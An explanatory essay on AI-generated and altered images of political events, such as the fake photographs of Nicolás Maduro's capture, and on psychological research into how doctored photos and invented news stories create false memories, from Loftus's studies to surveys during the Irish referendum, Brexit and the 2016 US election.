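# Synthetic reenactments of political events and the distortion of collective memory

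## What synthetic reenactments are and how memory of public events goes wrong

A synthetic reenactment is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio scene of a past political event, real or invented. One widely shared example is an invented scene of a real event, the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, by US forces on 3 January 2026. The picture, which dates from the same day, shows Maduro with his hands behind his back and a man in fatigues holding each arm. One of the men has "DEA", for Drug Enforcement Administration, on his uniform. Tuquero (2026) reported in *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that an X user named Ian Weber wrote two days after the capture that he had made the picture with AI.

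No official photograph of Maduro in custody existed that morning. The one President Trump later posted showed him aboard a US warship in a grey tracksuit, eye shields and ear defenders, according to *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a check by EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network. The fake image circulated in Spanish, Italian, French and Polish. In *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) found that one Spanish post had 2.6 million views, that a Polish member of the European Parliament had shared the image, and that several online outlets had run it as a real photo.

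A view count measures how often a post was displayed. It doesn't show who believed the picture, and it shows even less about what anyone will remember of the capture in a year. The subject here is that later memory, which is partly independent of whether a fake fools anyone on the day.

A synthetic reenactment does not have to be deceptive. A documentary maker may generate a scene and tell viewers it is an illustration. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for the company's video generator, gives the example of a protest scene that may be a legitimate creative work but becomes disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. The term is also broader than *deepfake*, which here means AI-made video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. News reports often call any AI-made picture a "deepfake", including those of Maduro.

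### Four types of reenactment

It helps to sort these scenes by whether they are based on a genuine recording, a genuine event without a public recording, or neither. Speech by a known politician should have its own category because people treat a statement as an event.

*An altered record of a real event.* In January 2026 the official White House account posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, that showed her in tears after her arrest over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, in which she was not crying, as Fortune (2026) reported. The next day she released her own video of the arrest, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried. Almost everything in the altered picture was real, but the edit changed her composure, which is the part a supporter or an opponent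 would be most likely to take away.

Some synthetic reenactments show an invented scene of a real event that no public footage showed. The Maduro picture is one example. Another is an image, seen more than 4.6 million times, of him in white pyjamas in a military cargo plane. Eleven days after the capture, Dirga (2026) was still debunking supposed recordings of the arrest for the Australian news agency AAP, in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*. These scenes are awkward to correct because the event itself did happen.

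Some fabricated scenes show events that never happened. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon drew official denials and coincided with a brief dip in share prices. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside the fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest from the same year. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covers a less dramatic case, a video of a crowd marching with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags. British viewers have seen real crowds with those flags, so they have little reason to suspect the video.

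Some synthetic reenactments make a living or dead politician appear to speak. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) examined a clip of the US vice president asking for another chance and admitting that "things are bad". Vance had asked for "another chance" at a summit, but the video was AI-made. NDTV's *Prison Escape To Dance With Judge, AI Rewrites Maduro's US Capture Narrative* describes a clip in which a courtroom sketch of Maduro comes to life and declares himself a prisoner of war. MPR News (2025) reported that users of OpenAI's Sora 2 had made videos of dead historical figures doing things they never did.

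These categories can overlap. After the Caracas raid, a photograph circulated that seemed to show the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, in ruins. Someone had used AI to alter a real photograph from 2013 so that it showed destruction that never happened. The categories are still useful, mainly because they help a fact-checker decide what to look for. A fact-checker can compare an altered record with the original, and can check an invented speech against a transcript if one exists. For an explosion that never happened, there is only the absence of other evidence, and in the mausoleum's case the Hugo Chávez Foundation had to film the building to show that it was intact.

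Each type has its usual tools. To alter a record, a user uploads a photograph to an image generator and describes the change or marks the region to repaint, and the program preserves the surroundings. Wu and colleagues note that one current service, Google's Nano Banana Pro, accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five people recognisable from picture to picture, so one user can produce a series of "photographs" that seem to corroborate one another. An invented scene needs only a written prompt. Sora, like most such generators, is a diffusion model. It starts from what looks like static and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the text, until a scene remains (text-to-video). It can also animate a still picture (image-to-video). *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) combines several methods of fabricating speech to build a test set for detection software. Face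 swapping puts a new face on a person in an existing video and keeps the movements and the sound. Lip synchronisation repaints the mouth to fit new audio. Portrait animation makes a single still image move to match a voice or another person's filmed performance, and *Why Fake?* (2026) calls the transfer of motion from such a performance face reenactment. Voice cloning supplies the audio by reading out any text in a voice copied from a recording.

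### Collective memory, and why it is mostly memory of coverage

Collective memory is the account of the past that members of a group share and treat as their own. The idea goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who argued in *Les cadres sociaux de la mémoire* (1925) that people recall even private experiences within frameworks their groups supply, such as a family's stories or a church's calendar. In his view, individuals do the remembering, not a group mind, but they do it as members of groups, using shared landmarks.

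In 1999 the sociologist Jeffrey Olick distinguished "collected" memory, the sum of what individuals recall, from the collective memory found in monuments, textbooks, ceremonies and public argument. Psychologists have mostly studied the collected kind, because they can measure it by asking many people the same question and seeing where the answers agree. Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto asked Americans of different generations to list their presidents and found that every generation tended to recall the earliest, the most recent and Abraham Lincoln. Experiments on AI-made images also measure what individuals remember. It is much harder to test how any effect on individuals carries over to a country's textbooks and ceremonies.

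A second complication is that a group's memory is supposed to be selective. In *High-Risk Memories?*, a study of how chatbots describe wartime atrocities in Ukraine, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) treat history and collective memory as selective reconstructions, so that what counts as misrepresenting the past depends partly on which interpretation prevails in a community. There is a plain answer to whether US forces bombed a mausoleum, but not to whether Venezuelans experienced the capture as a liberation, and much of the AI-made material from that week was about the second question. Makhortykh and colleagues also say that the long-term consequences of generative AI for individual and collective remembrance remain unclear, which seems the right starting point.

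Very few people witness the political events they remember. Halbwachs spoke of "remembering" national events that he knew only from newspapers and the testimony of others. Someone in Lisbon or Chicago who remembers the fall of Maduro remembers broadcasts, posts and conversations. People who were in the street in Caracas can check a false picture against what they saw, but those who followed the news can only check one piece of coverage against another. The genuine report and the fake may have reached them on the same phone within the same ten minutes.

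### From seeing a clip to misremembering its source

Psychologists call memory *reconstructive* because a person who remembers an event assembles an account from stored fragments and fills the gaps with general knowledge and things learned since. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which even people who can recall past days of their lives in great and accurate detail accepted false suggestions as often as everyone else did.

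Suppose that Ana, in Lisbon, watches a television report on the capture, with street interviews from Venezuela in which some people are glad and others are frightened. The next day she sees a clip on X in which an elderly woman kneels in the road, crying and clutching a flag, and another thanks Trump. This clip exists, and the post that Tuquero traced had 5.3 million views. A girl vanishes in the background and the Venezuelan flags have the wrong stars, because the clip was made with AI. Ana is scrolling and misses these errors. She takes in the kneeling woman, her tears and the flag, but barely notices the name of the account.

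Six weeks later, both memories have faded. When a colleague asks how Venezuelans took the news, Ana thinks first of the kneeling woman, because that image is the most vivid one she has. She then has to judge where it came from, a process called *source monitoring*. *False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) summarises the main account of this process, which holds that memories carry no reliable tag of origin and that people infer the origin, quickly and often without noticing, from qualities such as vividness, perceptual detail and familiarity. The scene is sharp, familiar and about Venezuela, as a memory of a news report would be, so Ana answers that she saw old women on television, on their knees, thanking the Americans. She has attributed the scene to the wrong source and left out the mixed street interviews.

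Ana's case is made up, but its steps come from laboratory work that began in the early 1970s. In the study that started much of that work, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents, then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report broken glass, though the film showed none. Hundreds of studies have since used the same three steps: an event, misleading information, and a memory test. The *misinformation effect* is the change in a person's memory of an event caused by misleading information they encounter afterward.

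Two of the conditions that strengthen the effect, delay and repetition, apply to Ana. People accept misleading information more readily the longer after the event they receive it, probably because their memory of the event has become too faint for them to notice the conflict. Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a car chase, then suggested false details either once or three times. Three exposures produced more errors than one, and there were more still when the repetitions came in different forms, such as text and video. Ana's situation is similar when a scene reaches her as a clip, then as a still, then as a friend's description.

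Some fakes also carry false cues to their own source. According to EBU Spotlight, the most widely circulated early version of the Maduro picture looked like a photograph of a television screen, with text resembling a news ticker along the bottom. Somebody had added a date stamp and a grainy effect to another, clearer version. People usually worry that such tricks hamper detection software, but they might also distort memory, since a person who later recalls a ticker has good reason to conclude that they were watching the news. This is only a plausible guess from the theory.

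Of the four types, the laboratory effect best fits an altered record, where a viewer saw the true version first and the false one later. The Maduro picture reverses that order, since the fake came out before the genuine photograph, when viewers had no genuine image to remember. An event that never happened also leaves no original memory to distort. The closest laboratory parallel is the implantation study, in which researchers persuade people that they lived through a whole childhood episode, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. A pooled analysis of eight such studies put the success rate at about 30%. That figure shouldn't be applied to political scenes, because the experiments used personal events and, in many cases, repeated interviews and help from relatives, all of which a passing clip lacks.

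Researchers have also debated what happens to the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza showed people a theft involving a hammer, misled some of them with a text that mentioned a screwdriver, and then asked them to choose between a hammer and a wrench. The misled group picked the hammer about as often as the others. The original memory may therefore survive, with people reporting the suggested detail only when it is an available answer or when they never remembered the original detail. Loftus and colleagues say this debate has died down without being settled. Some of the effect may also come from people giving the answer they think the experimenter wants. A 2025 replication of a classic study, in which a stop sign was misdescribed as a yield sign, concluded that this compliance may play a part but that memory itself does too.

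Three related terms will recur:

- *Familiarity* is the feeling of having met something before, and it can arrive without any recollection of where or when. A second viewing strengthens it whether the thing viewed is genuine or fake.
- The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has met it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported it in 1977, when students rated plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and gave the repeated ones rising marks for truth even where they were false.
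- The *continued influence effect* is the lasting effect of a false claim on a person's reasoning after they have learned that it is false. Someone who accepts that the mausoleum photograph was a fake may still count the mausoleum when asked what the raid destroyed.

People can also mistake real images for fakes. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed, pointed out that someone who has seen five pictures of Maduro in custody, each in a different outfit, may decide that all of them are fake, including the real one. This is also a failure to tell where a picture came from, and studies that count only false acceptance will miss it.

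### False memory, false belief and guessing

A *false memory* is a report of remembering something that did not happen, or happened differently. A *false belief* is weaker, because the person accepts that the thing happened but has no sense of remembering it. Someone who guesses has neither and answers only because they were asked. All three can produce the same answer on a questionnaire.

Distinguishing false memories from false beliefs can greatly change a study's headline figure. In one study of implanted memories, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of participants came to remember committing a crime in adolescence that never happened. When other researchers reanalyzed the data using stricter criteria, they classed 26% as false memories and 43% as false beliefs. Psychologists have also documented the reverse, "non-believed memories", in which a person still pictures an event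 but no longer thinks it took place. Ana could end up with such a memory if somebody showed her the missing stars.

The wording of survey answers can help separate people who remember seeing an event from people who remember only that it happened. Frenda and colleagues analysed a survey in which readers of the online magazine Slate saw a photograph and caption for a political event, sometimes an invented one. Readers could answer "I remember seeing this", or, if they had no memory of seeing the event, "I remember it happening". Two other answers were for those who did not remember it at all and those who remembered it differently. For the invented events, 27% of the 5,269 respondents chose the first answer and about 23% the second. The rate of false memory is therefore about half if both answers count, but about a quarter if a false memory must include a sense of having seen the event.

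The second answer is ambiguous. In ordinary English, "I remember it happening" can mean that someone recalls the day, or just that they believe they knew about the event. No option allowed for "I think so, but I'm guessing", so this was the easiest choice for a respondent who found the caption plausible and vaguely familiar. If the question had been "Did this happen?", with only yes or no as answers, the same person would have said yes and we would know even less. If the only options had been "I remember seeing this" and "I don't remember it", some of these respondents would have been counted as having a false memory and others would not, even though what they remembered was the same.

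With AI-made scenes in circulation, even the strict answer, "I remember seeing this", is no longer reliable evidence of a false memory. Slate's respondents could hardly have seen those captioned pictures before the survey, so a claim to remember seeing the event was almost certainly wrong. Ana, however, did see the clip of the kneeling woman. If a survey shows her a still from it and she ticks "I remember seeing this", she is telling the truth, and a researcher would be wrong to score her answer as a false memory. To detect whether she mistook the clip for a real event, the survey would have to ask where she saw it and whether she thinks it was real.

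## Experiments with doctored photographs and invented news stories

Most of the evidence on false memory for public events predates AI image generators. Psychologists edited photographs by hand or wrote a few lines of fake news, showed them to people and asked what they remembered. They usually made the fakes themselves, so participants, unlike Ana, could not have seen them before the study. The main drawback is that participants nearly always answered within minutes of seeing the fake.

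### Two protests with added crowds and riot police

Brian Walski, a Los Angeles Times photographer covering the invasion of Iraq in 2003, merged two of his pictures of a British soldier directing Iraqis to take cover. A journalist at another paper noticed that some people in the background appeared twice, and Walski lost his job. Elizabeth Loftus said this case led her to study doctored news photographs, according to *Elizabeth Loftus and Memory* (2007), an article in her university's student paper, New University.

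In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian participants original or doctored photographs of two protests. One was the famous 1989 picture from Beijing of a lone man in front of a line of tanks, and the doctored version added dense crowds on both sides. The other showed a peaceful march against the war in Iraq by the Colosseum in Rome on 15 February 2003. The researchers added riot police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to the Rome picture. They edited the photographs with Microsoft Picture It!, a program for home users. Eight judges rated two doctored versions of the Rome picture, and the researchers used the one rated more violent.

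The teaching notes *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history* describe the first experiment, in which 187 students with an average age of 22 filled in a printed questionnaire in their classrooms. Each student saw photographs of both protests, with the version of each chosen at random. The first page contained the two photographs and a question about which events they showed. The next page repeated one photograph with a caption. The students then turned the page and answered questions about that event from memory, with instructions not to look back.

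Of the students who had seen the genuine Rome photograph, 34% said that people were injured at the demonstration, compared with 67% of those who had seen the doctored one. The second group was also more likely to recall clashes with police and damage to property, and rated the event as more violent and more negative. Students who saw the Beijing photograph with added crowds gave higher estimates of how many people took part, but did not rate the event as any more or less violent.

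A second experiment, with 112 people aged 50 to 84, found similar effects. Participants also rated how likely they would be to join a demonstration like the one in Rome, and those who had seen the riot police gave lower ratings. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* gives a total of 299 participants, but the finding on willingness to protest comes from only one rating by each of these 112 people.

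It isn't clear how much of this is memory. A student who had forgotten whether anyone was hurt in Rome could sensibly have inferred an answer from the photograph they had just seen of riot police among the marchers. The students' reported familiarity with the Rome event is consistent with this: 73.6% of those shown the genuine picture called themselves highly familiar with it, against 51.6% of those shown the doctored one, and people who feel they know less about an event have more reason to rely on a picture of it. The researchers revealed the doctoring at the end of the session, as ethics required, so they could not test whether the students would still remember the riot police a month later.

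Robert Nash later varied how convincing such pictures were, in *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018).

### Slate's five invented events

Slate's May 2010 survey tested whether people would remember events that had never happened, whereas the Rome and Beijing pictures had changed the details of real ones. Readers thought the experiment was about how perceptions of political moments change over time. They first saw two real events: the 2005 law aimed at preventing the death of Terri Schiavo, a woman in a persistent vegetative state, and the certification of George W. Bush's victory in Florida in 2000. Next they saw one of five invented events, chosen at random, and finally Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the United Nations about Iraq's weapons.

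With both "remember" answers counted, the rate of false memory averaged 50%, but Frenda and colleagues found large differences between the five events:

| Invented event | What really happened | Photograph | Remembered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs an ad linking Barack Obama to the pastor Jeremiah Wright, then withdraws it (2008) | She never aired one, though Republicans made an ad about the two men | Still from the Republican ad, altered to look like hers | 68% |
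| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning his daughter's sexuality (2004) | The moderator raised the subject, and Cheney thanked Edwards for his remarks | Genuine | 65% |
| Obama shakes hands with Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, president of Iran (2009) | There is no public record that they ever met | Altered | 47% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman says he will vote to convict Bill Clinton of perjury (1999) | He voted "not guilty" | Altered | 40% |
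| Bush entertains the baseball star Roger Clemens at his ranch after Hurricane Katrina (2005) | Clemens never visited the ranch | Altered | 31% |

The two invented events that most people remembered were the closest to something real. Many readers had presumably watched Cheney and Edwards discuss Cheney's daughter, and the caption changed only who raised the subject and how Cheney reacted. The photograph was genuine, so image editing cannot explain the 65%. The average of 50% depends heavily on the choice of events, and five less plausible inventions would have produced a lower average.

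Some readers also described their reactions to these events, which hadn't happened. One wrote of the Clinton ad that "it solidified my disgust with Mrs. Clinton as a candidate". Another, who remembered Lieberman's vote, recalled mixed emotions and thought that he had followed his conscience. The survey included a question about how they felt at the time, which invited such answers.

Slate then told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out. Overall, 63% chose correctly, but only 53% of those who had claimed to remember the false event did. The rest of that group, 1,256 people or 24% of the whole sample, picked a true event instead. They probably include some readers who were still sure of the false event and others who had stopped trusting their memories and guessed wrong, but the survey had no question to separate the two.

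The survey also can't show what the images added, because no group read the captions without photographs. The researchers didn't measure how readily these readers say "I remember" to anything plausible, either. Readers who remembered more of the true events were more likely to remember the false one. Frenda and colleagues suggest that political awareness may make people more susceptible, but the same pattern would appear if some readers say yes more easily. The readers were volunteers, and about 60% of them called themselves progressive and 5% conservative. They answered as soon as they had seen each item. A week later, their memory of the invented event might have faded, or the event might have become harder to tell from real news.

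Political leaning made a difference for two of the five invented events. Liberals' odds of remembering Bush and Clemens at the ranch (the share who remembered it divided by the share who didn't) were 3.2 times those of conservatives. Conservatives' odds of remembering the Obama handshake were 1.9 times those of liberals, but this counts only the stricter answer, "I remember seeing this". Neither estimate is precise, because the survey included only 285 conservatives, and about 57 of them would have seen each invented event. The 95% confidence interval for the Bush item runs from 1.4 to 7.3.

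Frenda and colleagues explain the two differences by what they call attitudinal congruence, or, more plainly, *partisan fit*. They propose that people form a memory of a politician's act more easily when they dislike the politician and disapprove of the act, or when they like the politician and approve of the act.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 205 other people online and told them that the events had never happened. These participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much they approved of each act and how they felt about each political side. A smaller gap between the two ratings meant a better fit. Fit was calculated from each person's own ratings, but the group averages illustrate it. Liberals rated Republicans 2.43 on average and Bush's supposed holiday 1.79, a gap of 0.64, while conservatives rated them 5.00 and 2.42, a gap of 2.58. Fit differed between liberals and conservatives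 for the Bush and Obama events but not for the Clinton and Lieberman ones, which matches the memory results. Participants also found the better-fitting events more realistic and easier to imagine.

This is suggestive, but the follow-up measured attitudes, not memory. Frenda and colleagues left out the Cheney item because it involved two politicians. The Obama item is also a weaker case than the Bush one. Liberals gave the handshake an average approval of 4.59, slightly above the midpoint, so most would not have had much trouble reconciling it with their liking for Obama.

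### Photographs that prove nothing

*Photographs cause false memories for the news* (Strange, Garry and colleagues, 2011) compared the same false news with and without a picture, which Slate's survey had not done. In the experiment, 98 psychology students in New Zealand saw 40 headlines on a screen for four seconds each. After each headline, they had eight seconds to say whether they remembered learning about the event, only knew that it had happened, or neither. Two of the headlines were false, one about Saddam Hussein surviving an assassination attempt in prison and the other about Tony Blair being criticized for a botched rescue attempt in Baghdad.

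Half of the headlines came with genuine photographs that gave no evidence for the headline. The Hussein story appeared with pictures of his statue coming down in Baghdad. The Blair story had one picture of him looking dejected and another of him speaking in Parliament.

Students claimed to remember the false headlines more often when they came with photographs. This was a medium-sized effect, with the two averages a little over half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.58). Photographs also raised the share of true headlines that students claimed to remember, from 27% to 45%. They had no reliable effect on how often students gave the weaker answer, that they only knew of the event.

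Strange and colleagues think the photograph helps people imagine the story. Someone who sees Blair in Parliament can easily picture angry protesters, hostages and military advisers, and may take that ease as a sign that they have heard the story before. This is the same source-monitoring error as in Ana's case, but it happened within seconds and without any picture of the supposed event.

One objection is that 38 true headlines put pressure on students to say yes to the other two. Strange and colleagues reply that the students felt free to say no, since they neither remembered nor knew about 45% of the true headlines that came without photographs. They also argue, more convincingly, that any such pressure would apply equally to headlines with and without photographs, so it cannot explain the difference between them. However, the experiment used only two false headlines, and just five students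 claimed to remember one that came without a photograph. It is therefore better evidence that photographs have an effect than of how large that effect is.

A picture can also change what people recall of a report they have already read. Frenda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read a news report about a hurricane and some then saw a photograph of the aftermath. Those who saw the photograph were more likely to recall deaths and injuries that the report had not mentioned. A propagandist may therefore be able to achieve some of the effect of a synthetic reenactment by placing an archive photograph next to a false sentence.

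### Invented scandals before and after a referendum

In *False Memories for Fake News During Ireland’s Abortion Referendum*, Murphy, Loftus, Grady and colleagues (2019) studied false memories during a campaign, whereas Slate's readers had looked back over a decade of news. The researchers surveyed 3,140 people in the week before the vote of 25 May 2018, in which a "yes" meant lifting the constitutional ban on abortion.

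Each person read six short stories with unaltered photographs, four true and two invented. In one invented story, a campaign had to destroy 25,000 posters because American lobbyists had helped pay for them. In the other, a campaigner made an inflammatory remark about a recent sexual-assault trial. Each invented story had a "yes" version and a "no" version, and everyone saw one scandal about each side. The two versions of the poster story were almost identical apart from the names, so a difference in responses to them could not come from one being better written.

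Respondents could also answer "I don't remember this but I believe it happened", an option Slate's readers did not have. About 48% remembered at least one of the two invented stories, and 37% said they had seen or heard about one. In total, 63% remembered or believed at least one. People who remembered a story could say where they had first come across it, and they named a specific source, such as television or social media, about 94% of the time for true stories and 85% of the time for invented ones. One 19-year-old man wrote that the posters "shouldn't have been burned", although the story had not mentioned burning.

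Voters were more likely to remember or believe the poster story when it was about the opposing side's posters. Among "yes" voters, 54% remembered or believed the scandal about the "no" posters, compared with 38% of "no" voters. Among "no" voters, 40% remembered or believed the scandal about the "yes" posters, compared with 30% of "yes" voters. Both gaps remained when Murphy and colleagues counted only people who said they had seen or heard the story.

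The remark about the trial produced no reliable gap in either version. Many written comments were about the trial, which was real, so it was unclear what people were claiming to remember. Murphy and colleagues dropped this story from their later analyses. The decision was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result and without a preregistered analysis plan.

Participants also took a ten-item vocabulary test as a rough measure of cognitive ability. The partisan difference was larger among people with lower scores. The paper reports a 14-fold effect of partisan fit, but in its statistical model that figure applies to someone who scored zero on the test. At the average score of 7.6, the same model puts the odds of remembering a scandal about the other side at about 2.7 times the odds for one about a person's own side.

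After the last story, everyone read a warning that some participants had seen fabricated news, and could then tick any story they thought was fake. They ticked 47% of the fabricated stories and 19% of the true ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But only 31% of those who had remembered the poster story ticked it, and people were less likely to tick it when it damaged the side they opposed. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the remaining 69% had robust false memories. That may be too strong, because participants did not rate their memories again after the warning, and 15% of the whole sample ticked nothing.

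In *Misremembering Brexit*, Greene, Nash and Murphy used a similar method with 1,299 people in the UK in early 2020, this time registering their hypotheses in advance. The invented scandals involved ballots in a skip outside a polling station and illegal foreign donations that WikiLeaks had supposedly exposed. Each person read both scandals about the same campaign, either Leave or Remain, and 44% remembered at least one. People remembered an average of 0.59 invented scandals when the stories hurt the other side and 0.50 when the stories hurt their own. The difference is in the predicted direction but small (d = 0.11).

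Before the stories, all participants had watched a fake television report that insulted either Leavers or Remainers. Greene and colleagues expected an insult to a person's own side to increase the partisan difference. Their planned analysis didn't confirm this, but the effect appeared in a later analysis that counted only specific memories, so it is a hypothesis for another study to test.

### The 2016 election and the Capitol riot

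Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023), in *From Primary to Presidency*, followed a group of Americans through the 2016 presidential election. Just before the vote, 414 of them read 18 short news items about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, six of them false. The researchers deliberately kept the test less suggestive than earlier ones, with one-sentence items, and counted only the answer "I remember this happening". The shares who gave it were:

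| False item | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Trump held a fundraiser for the Flint water crisis | 22% | 5% |
| Clinton embezzled funds meant for other candidates | 27% | 11% |
| Clinton swore at a Trump supporter | 11% | 4% |
| Clinton paused her campaign to raise money for hurricane victims | 10% | 7% |
| A photo showed Trump shaking hands with Vladimir Putin in Russia | 15% | 12% |
| Trump used a racial slur against Hispanics while in Mexico | 15% | 16% |

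More Republicans than Democrats remembered the first three items, which suited Republicans, but Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to remember the last three, which should have suited Democrats. Much of the difference came from the 47 Republicans who had supported Trump in the primaries. Of these, 65% remembered at least one false item, compared with 23% to 39% in the other groups. They also tended to remember the false items that made Trump look bad more often than the other groups did, although that difference was not statistically significant. This tendency would be expected from a general readiness to say "I remember" but not from partisan fit.

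These rates are well below Slate's. The plainer format may be part of the reason, but the events, the people and the definition of remembering also differed. Later deepfake experiments compare text and video more directly.

Grady and colleagues also had a record of what participants had said months earlier, which is rare in this field. In May, participants had rated the candidates from 0 to 100. In the autumn they tried to recall those ratings, and their current feelings predicted their answers better than their original ratings did. They had just stated their current feelings in the same survey, which may have pulled the recalled ratings closer to those feelings. When the researchers later explained this kind of bias, only 24% of participants accepted that it might have affected them.

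In another study of the same election, *Politically Incorrect Memories*, Black, Frenda and colleagues (2018) separated exposure to a fake from the memory test. They asked people whether they remembered true and fabricated statements from the first presidential debate. People who had already encountered a fabricated statement were more likely to remember it as part of the debate. This design is closer to how a fake clip would work, since a person sees the clip on one occasion and tries to remember the real event on another.

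The main study of false memories of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is by Dustin Calvillo, Justin Harris and Whitney Hawkins. Ellwood (2022), in *Both Democrats and Republicans misremember events surrounding the Capital riot*, reported that they showed 12 stories to 117 Democrats and 113 Republicans. Six were false, three favouring Democrats and three favouring Republicans. One of the false stories was that the Republican congresswoman Lauren Boebert had given rioters a tour of the building the day before. Another was that the left-wing movement Antifa had claimed responsibility for turning a peaceful protest into a riot. Democrats and Republicans each remembered more of the false stories that favoured their own party.

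In all, 80% of participants remembered at least one false story, compared with 48% in Ireland, but they had six chances to do so rather than two. If each answer were independent, a rate of about 24% per story would produce the 80% figure. The rate per invented story in Ireland was higher, at 32%.

A more serious problem is that Calvillo and his colleagues took their false stories from a fact-checking website, so the claims had already circulated. A Republican who said he remembered the Antifa story may well have heard it on the radio in January 2021. The study is good evidence that the two parties remember the riot differently, but it can't show that reading the stories in an experiment created false memories.

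### Does partisan fit explain who misremembers?

The best support for partisan fit comes from the Irish poster story, where the same scandal produced opposite results depending on which campaign it named. The Brexit study also supports it. Greene and colleagues asked participants how badly each scandal reflected on the campaign, and the partisan difference appeared only among those who thought it reflected badly. Partisan fit predicts this because a scandal that a reader doesn't find damaging has no particular fit with disliking the campaign.

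Results elsewhere are mixed. The effect of partisan fit appeared in two of Slate's five events, one of the two Irish stories and three of the six false items from 2016. PsyPost's *Political partisanship appears to have a surprisingly powerful influence* describes another study, in which partisans remembered identical protest events differently. The protest was the left-leaning Women's March, so it is unclear whether liberals would do the same with a right-leaning one. Researchers often explain a missing effect by saying that people did not read the item as intended. Grady and colleagues, for instance, suggest that Trump's supporters may not have seen a handshake with Putin as a bad thing. This may be true, but unless someone measures how people read the item, the explanation is compatible with almost any result. Studies should routinely check this, as the Brexit study did.

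Plausibility seems to matter more than party. In Ireland, 35% of people who did not intend to vote remembered the scandal about the "no" posters, while 16% remembered the one about the "yes" posters. These people had no vote to justify, but the news that spring had linked foreign money mainly to the "no" campaign, so the "no" story sounded more like things they had already heard. The same process could produce some of the partisan gaps. A Democrat who has read fifty stories about Trump's misconduct has more stories to confuse a new one with, even if he doesn't want to believe it.

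People may also tick "I remember this" under a story that embarrasses the other party to support their own side, even if they don't remember it. They face no penalty for doing so, and Calvillo himself raised this possibility about his participants. They also reported remembering more of the *true* stories that favoured their party, which could reflect the same motive, different news diets or real differences in memory. In studies of political beliefs, the gap between the parties typically shrinks by a quarter to a third when researchers pay for correct answers or discourage partisan answering in other ways. If the same is true of false memories, most of the partisan difference is sincere, but the experiments described here did not offer such payments.

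The Brexit study helps to separate memory from willingness to say yes. People who scored higher on a quiz about Brexit were better at telling true stories from false ones, whereas people who reported following the debate closely were more likely to "remember" any story, true or false. So at least some false memories in these surveys come from people claiming to remember too readily, perhaps because those who follow politics don't like to admit that they missed something. But the partisan difference persisted in both Ireland and Britain when only specific memories counted, and a wish to hurt the other side does not alone explain why someone would add a detail about burning to a story about posters.

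A more recent experiment shows that the partisan difference can change. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), researchers demonstrated to some of their 1,026 American partisans that they were biased, then showed everyone true and false political news. Those who had seen the demonstration reported fewer false memories, especially of stories that suited their party. They may have formed fewer false memories or become more careful about claiming to remember. Because the demonstration came before the false news, the experiment did not test whether it would help someone who already has a false memory.

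## Historical films and remembered footage that never existed

The experiments so far used still photographs and short texts. Before AI, the closest thing to a synthetic video reenactment was the historical film, and psychologists have measured how clips from such films affect people who have also read the true account. Other researchers have asked people about news footage that never existed, and many say they have seen it.

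### The storming of the Winter Palace

On the night of 25 October 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, Bolshevik forces took the Winter Palace in Petrograd, the seat of the Provisional Government. Nobody filmed it, and it was less dramatic than most people imagine. Small groups got in through poorly guarded entrances over several hours and arrested the ministers in the early morning.

The great charge across the square comes from a theatrical performance in 1920, when the director Nikolai Evreinov staged the storming outside the palace as a public spectacle for its third anniversary. *Storming the Winter Palace (1920)*, a Michigan State University page about the surviving film of the performance, puts the number of participants at over 10,000. It lists scenes of soldiers arriving in trucks, head of government Alexander Kerensky making a speech, and a crowd of workers and soldiers storming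 the building.

Photographs of this spectacle later appeared on posters and in Soviet history books as records of 1917, according to Pushkin House's *The 1920 'Mass Spectacle' which blurred the lines of the October Revolution* (2018). The best known shows revolutionaries running across Palace Square. An unedited print also shows spectators and a control tower in the middle of the square, which someone retouched out. The picture was taken in daylight, but both the seizure of the palace and the 1920 performance took place at night, so it probably shows a rehearsal. Pushkin House says that people passed it off as documentary proof both knowingly and unknowingly.

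This photograph, like the picture of Maduro between two agents, shows an invented scene of a real event, and it is still in use after the end of the state that first used it. The magazine Diaphanes searched the Getty Images website and found eight versions of the photograph for sale, differing only in cropping, caption and date. Four were captioned as the revolution of 1917. The others were attributed to a 1920 theatrical reenactment, another from 1921, and Sergei Eisenstein's film *October*.

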